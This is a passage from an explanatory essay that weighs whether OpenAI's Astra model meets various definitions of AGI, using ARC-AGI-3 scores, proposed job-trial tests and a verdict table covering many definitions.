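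| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning when its memory was intact. The best run with intact memory cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run in the standard harness, probably because the model did not have to work out each game again after every move.

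OpenAI has a good case for its settings. The people who took the test could remember why they had made their last move, so deleting the model's reasoning handicaps it relative to them. OpenAI also uses the same settings in its products and says it did not design them for this test. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

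The fair comparison is therefore 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement. But the whole system seems the right thing to judge when asking whether any machine can learn these games. Burnell and colleagues proposed judging whole systems on DeepMind's ten faculties, and employers will use the system rather than the bare model. The same standard must then apply to Astra's competitors. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level.

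A harness shouldn't include the strategy for a particular game, because then the engineer who wrote it has done part of the thinking. General memory settings don't have this problem. A third set-up, in which ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, is harder to judge. Astra built a maze solver for one game and later added programs to handle combat and moving guards. It wrote these tools itself, but the human players had nothing similar, so the result doesn't compare Astra with people on equal terms.

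### Tests on real tasks

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The two would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

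Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but hardly any well-educated adult could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The list is still useful because the tasks differ so much that training for one would help little with the others. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could probably manage the video game, but nobody appears to have tested it on all ten tasks.

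Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes something closer to a job trial. A judge designs several days of work for someone with an internet-connected computer. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give feedback on the calls it takes. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Developers can't prepare for the test because they don't know what the work will be. The test also checks whether a system learns from instruction and remembers it the next day, which most benchmarks don't.

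Success at one job would not show generality, so judges would have to repeat the trial with many kinds of work, and Ng does not specify how many. He thought it would be good if every AI system failed, because that would reduce hype and the risk of an investment bubble. No one seems to have reported running the test on Astra.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's. It found evidence on several components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's test. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal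 model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

### Verdicts by definition

The next table applies the same question to the definitions in the earlier sections and to those of Chollet, Marcus and Brundage, and Ng. The verdicts are one reading of the public evidence, and none of the people or organisations named in the table made them. "Not tested" includes cases where no usable test exists.

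| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict (own reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Replacing human intelligence in nearly any phase of industry or war | Low scores in office automation alone | No |
| Legg and Hutter | A high value on a formula that nobody can compute | None possible | Not tested |
| Fridman's test | Building a company worth $1 billion | No known attempt | Not tested |
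| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth across many fields | Stronger than models they already accept | Yes |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learning to exceed humans at anything important they do | Fast learning in puzzle games | Not tested |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% in office automation; no manual work | No |
| OpenAI–Microsoft profit test | Ability to earn about $100 billion | Depends on a forecast | Not tested |
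| DeepMind's Emerging AGI | At least an unskilled person's level on most mental tasks | Well above the 2023 chatbots at this level | Yes |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | The median skilled adult's level on most mental tasks | No broad comparison with skilled adults | Not tested |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | At least the human median in each | Several tests still missing | Not tested |
| Hassabis | Every human mental ability, including Einstein's | New results about prime numbers, but no new theory | No |
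| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten domains, including storing memories | No published score; keeps memories in notes | No |
| METR | Nearly all non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects | Far from full marks on professional tasks | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beating 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation | Same | No |
| Coffee and robot student tests | Making coffee in a strange house; earning a degree | No known attempt | Not tested |
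| Nilsson's employment test | Ability to do ordinary jobs, many of them manual | Robots cannot yet do most manual work | No |
| Embodied AGI, level 5 | Almost any physical task in daily life | Same | No |
| Tong test | Open-ended tasks and good values in a simulated world | ARC-AGI-3 is much narrower | Not tested |
| Metaculus, both questions | One system passing four set tests | Both questions still open in October 2026 | Not tested |
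| High-level machine intelligence | Every task better and more cheaply than workers | Fails many office tasks | No |
| Strong AGI | Virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply | Same | No |
| Transformative AI | Much faster growth in output or productivity | No such acceleration | No |
| EU and US state compute thresholds | More than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations in training | Trained on more than 100,000 chips | Yes |
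| Hawley and Blumenthal's superintelligence | Human-level ability, long independent work and potential to escape control | The testing programme is only a proposal | Not tested |
| White House "Super Intelligence" | Making predictions or decisions for human goals | Film recommenders qualify too | Yes |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Human efficiency in puzzle games only | Not tested |
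| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten varied tasks | No known trial of all ten | Not tested |
| Ng | Several days of unfamiliar work, done as well as a skilled human | No known trial | Not tested |

Astra clearly does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if physical work counts, because jobs that can be done from home account for less than half of US wages. If only desk work counts, the conclusion is the same but less certain, because it depends on benchmarks without human scores. The best evidence that Astra meets Hassabis's definition is a result in mathematics. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 240 apart, and OpenAI says Astra helped reduce that to 186. The result is original, but it improves an existing line of research, and Hassabis asked for something like relativity.

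OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training compute, so the "yes" for the compute thresholds is an estimate. An Nvidia Blackwell chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

Transformative AI gets a "no" because the growth has not happened. Interest rates give some idea of whether investors expect it. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. By that rule, the growth in Cotra's definition would add around 27 points. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra hardly changed them. Halperin also cites Andrews and Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average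 fallen slightly around major model releases. Investors do not seem to expect an economic transformation soon, though they can be wrong.

### Disputes about the word and disputes about the facts

Most people who disagreed about Astra accepted the same test results. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, concluded that AGI had arrived and was "barely competent". It used its own definition from August 2025, whose first stage requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, so Astra can meet Forrester's definition and still fail OpenAI's.

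Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who had already called the language models of 2023 AGI, told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the early language models were general but not very good. Ben Goertzel doesn't think Astra is AGI yet. He has used it and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Under many human-level definitions that would count in Astra's favour, but Goertzel is looking for a creative spark and doesn't find one.

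The argument about memory is also mainly about the definition of AGI. People could agree on what Astra remembers and still disagree about whether that is enough to qualify. OpenAI says Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search through earlier work. Forrester observes that Astra lost what it learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games when the run ended. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, provided it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues would switch off tools like notes and search before testing memory.

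In a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that the models available in February were already AGI. If they are right, Astra's release is irrelevant to whether AGI has arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world, and they call what the models do statistical approximation. Whether that could ever count as intelligence depends partly on the definition, but the two sides also disagree about whether the models can cope with unfamiliar work, which is a question of fact.

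There is little good evidence on that yet. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. That is one anecdote about an older model, and repeated trials of the kind Ng proposes would be much more informative. If Astra learned a series of unfamiliar jobs over several days each and did them as well as skilled people, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have to give up their claim about flexibility, even if they still refused to call it AGI. If it needed constant supervision, Chen and colleagues would have to explain why such broad knowledge was so hard to use.
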